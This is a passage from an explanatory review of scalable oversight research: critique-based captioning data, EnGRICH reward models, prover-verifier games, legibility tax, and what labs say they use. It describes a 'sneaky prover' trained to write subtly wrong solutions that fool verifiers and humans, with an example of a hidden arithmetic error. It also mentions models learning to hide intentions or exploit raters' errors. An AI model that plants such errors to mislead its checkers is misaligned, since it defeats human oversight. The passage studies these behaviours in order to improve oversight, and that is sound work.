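5. The annotator revises the critique until the new caption is accurate.

A vague critique fails at step 4, so the annotator learns immediately that it needs more work. A second person then checks every critique and caption. Annotators earn a bonus when this reviewer finds no errors, and reviewers earn one for valid corrections, so both have a reason to catch mistakes. The annotators had experience in fields such as film-making, and the team accepted only about 3% of more than 600 applicants, so these labels are not cheap.

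The process produced about 20,000 sets of draft, critique and final caption. The researchers held back 5,000 for testing and used the rest to train Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write captions, choose the better of two captions and write critiques. They scored its captions with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with the reference. Training on final captions alone raised the score from 3.7 to 12.0, and adding the critiques and preferences raised it to 18.2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5.1, but part of that gap is probably because the trained model had learned the style of the reference captions.

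To find out which qualities of a critique matter, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the human critiques in one of three ways and repeated the training:

- In the inaccurate version, it replaced a correct point with a false one, or invented a flaw in a caption that had none.
- In the incomplete version, it removed a correction that the caption needed.
- In the version without fixes, it left the complaint but removed the remedy. For example, "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is not wearing white".

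| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Better caption chosen | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, after the second check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Without fixes | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

With inaccurate critiques, the trained model was no better than chance at choosing the better caption. False points did more harm than missing ones on all three measures, which suggests that reviewers focused on catching every flaw may give too little weight to false alarms in training data. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because only the inaccurate version damaged critiques of captions that were already correct.

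The second human check improved the choice of captions by almost 17 points. This is some of the best evidence that more accurate feedback improves the trained model. The gain may overstate the benefit, because the test answers came from the same process as the checked training data, and a model trained on that data had also learned to match them. The study also has no model trained on captions that people wrote without a model's help, so we can't judge the effect of the assistance itself.

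### Learning from the reasons behind a preference

Detailed critiques are expensive, so in *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to get more use out of a small number of them. They trained reward models that write a comparison of two answers before choosing one. Ordinary training rewards such a model for choosing the answer people preferred. With only two options, it will often choose correctly for bad reasons, and training then reinforces those reasons.

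The researchers used 60,000 pairs of answers with human preferences, of which 12,000 also had human critiques. The method works as follows:

1. A large language model turns each human critique into a list of key points that a good comparison should cover.
2. A helper model learns to write such lists from the question and the two answers, so that it can also produce them for the 48,000 pairs without critiques.
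3. A second helper checks the reward model's comparison against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect.
4. The reward model earns nothing for choosing the wrong answer. For the right one, it earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to q, the quality of its reasons.

If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, then

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three of five points matched, q is 0.75 if the other two are missing and 0.60 if both are incorrect, so a false statement lowers q more than an omission does. When every attempt at a pair picks the wrong answer, the reward model revises one attempt after being shown the key points and how that attempt did on each, but not which answer people preferred. The first helper keeps learning throughout training, and the developer needs neither helper afterward.

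The researchers tested two base models on seven sets of human preferences and other reward-model tests. Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 65.9% when trained on preferences alone and 69.2% with EnGRICH. Gemma 3, with 12 billion, averaged 67.4% and 70.3%. In another test, the researchers kept all 60,000 preferences fixed and increased the number of human critiques from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Scores rose with each increase.

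Li and colleagues then took the step that most studies leave out. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter chatbot for 100 steps each, using different versions of the Gemma reward model:

| Reward model's training | Instruction following (IFEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chatbot before training) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Preferences only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Preferences and critiques, earlier method (RM-NLHF) | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
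| Preferences and critiques, EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

Richer human feedback therefore led to a better final model, at least on these tests. But the earlier method in the third row also learned from human critiques and did hardly any better than training on preferences alone, so how the developer uses the critiques matters as much as having them. EnGRICH also uses extra computation and another model's help during training, which could explain some of its lead. The study varied what people wrote down but not whether a model helped them judge, so it doesn't measure the effect of assistance.

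### Running the comparison on a small scale

EnGRICH's chatbots were small and their training was short, which suggests that a modest version of the missing experiment is now affordable. The ratings would probably be the main cost. A team could proceed like this:

1. Collect pairs of answers and have two randomly assigned groups rate all of them, one with help and one without. Give both groups the same total budget, so that the unaided group can use the money saved on assistance for more ratings.
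2. Train one reward model on each group's ratings and another on the assistant's own verdicts.
3. Train copies of the same chatbot against each reward model, repeating every run several times because results vary by chance.
4. Test the chatbots at several points in training, on new problems whose reference answers came from neither the raters nor the assistant.

If a chatbot trained on the assistant's verdicts does equally well, the raters have added nothing. Testing at several points matters because the harm from a shared error grows with training, as in the timing-fault example. Distinguishing a chatbot that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 63% of the time takes about 4,000 test problems, or fewer if the analysis compares their answers problem by problem. The team should also separately score the kinds of mistake the assistant tends to miss.

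A small chatbot may be less able than a frontier model to find and exploit the raters' errors, so a good result might not hold for larger systems. A bad result would still be a strong reason not to proceed.

### Training for answers that people can check

Instead of helping the rater, a developer can train the model to write answers that are easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to reach correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. People checked these solutions more slowly and less accurately than the starting model's.

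Their remedy is a game between a *prover*, which writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier*, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. As a helpful prover it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a sneaky prover it should write wrong ones that do. Training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
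2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier. Solutions that score below average for the problem receive a fixed penalty. Above-average solutions earn their score if they fit the role, and lose it if they don't.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and both models start again from their original state.

The verifier faces subtler errors each round, so the helpful prover can't rely on tricks that also work for wrong answers. In one late-round solution, the sneaky prover calculated how much paint three rooms need. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875 and so rounded up to four cans instead of three, but the rest of the solution was sound.

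The method worked with a verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. When the verifier was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, possibly because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes.

In the main human trial, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or paper. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and gave about 16,000 judgements, not counting those of four people who did no better than chance. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as well as the starting model's solutions, even though the trained model solved many more problems.

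The training therefore did more to prevent a loss of clarity than to improve clarity. The strict time limit may also exaggerate the value of clear writing, since someone with ten minutes could solve most of these problems alone. A pilot with ten contractors suggested that the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot as well. But those contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to create flawed examples for training critics, which would replace some of the bugs that people now insert by hand.

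Training a model to be clearer lowers its accuracy, which the researchers call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the loss at about 20 points, with the clearer model solving 60% of problems and a model trained only for correctness solving 80%. This is a lot to recover through better checking. If raters catch half of the more accurate model's 20 errors per 100 problems, they miss 10. To miss only 10 of the clearer model's 40 errors, they would have to catch three-quarters of them.

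Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and a second to translate its solutions into a form that a verifier can check, while keeping the same final answer. Training rewards the translator for a convincing solution when the answer is right and penalises it for one when the answer is wrong. In a test with older, small models, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, while their version of the original method scored 22.3%. They note that the original method may have scored so low partly because the prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. They did not test the translations on people, so it is unknown whether people would find them easier to judge.

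Kirchner and colleagues foresaw another advantage of a separate translator. Training a model's own reasoning to look good might teach the model to hide its intentions, and using a translator avoids training that reasoning. But the translation only shows why an answer is correct, not how the first model reached it. That is enough for a mathematics problem, but not for judging whether an agent acted in good faith.

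All these versions need problems with known answers, so they can help with open-ended work only if clear writing learned on one kind of task carries over to another. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

A verifier can also help after training, when a model answers new questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested this on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier. It reports that the exchange marked 52% of the answers as high-confidence, and 59.0% of those were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest. The high-confidence answers were still wrong too often to accept unchecked, but the gap is large enough to help decide which answers people should examine first. The gap was widest in mathematics, at 49 percentage points. In engineering, the high-confidence answers were right less often than the others, though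 there were only 25 questions.

### What laboratories say they use

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. This account and that of OpenAI's work on critics describe different things, although they seem to conflict.

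OpenAI built CriticGPT in 2024 with raters and data from its own training pipeline. But in December 2025 Trębacz and colleagues wrote that it was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". OpenAI's later code reviewer advises developers, and the company relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code. Neither the reviewer nor the checks involve training a model on the judgements of assisted raters.

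The statement by Bodkin and colleagues is a single sentence in a review of related work, and it isn't based on a survey of laboratories. It covers only what laboratories have documented, and a laboratory could give its raters a model's help without publishing the fact. The statement is therefore weak evidence that no laboratory does this, but it is a good reason not to assume that the ratings used to train a commercial model came from any of the methods described here.

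The same paper cites Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as placing the company at a stage where automatic reviews check AI-written code and people step in only for exceptions. This resembles routing, but Anthropic uses it to control its own software development, not to produce ratings for training.

The clearest documented use of assisted ratings in these sources is by Skywork AI, a smaller developer. Its annotators worked with search engines and language models, and the company used their labels to train eight reward models, which it released. Skywork AI used a set of working rules, not a formal protocol such as debate or recursive reward modelling, so this example does not contradict the claim about frontier laboratories.
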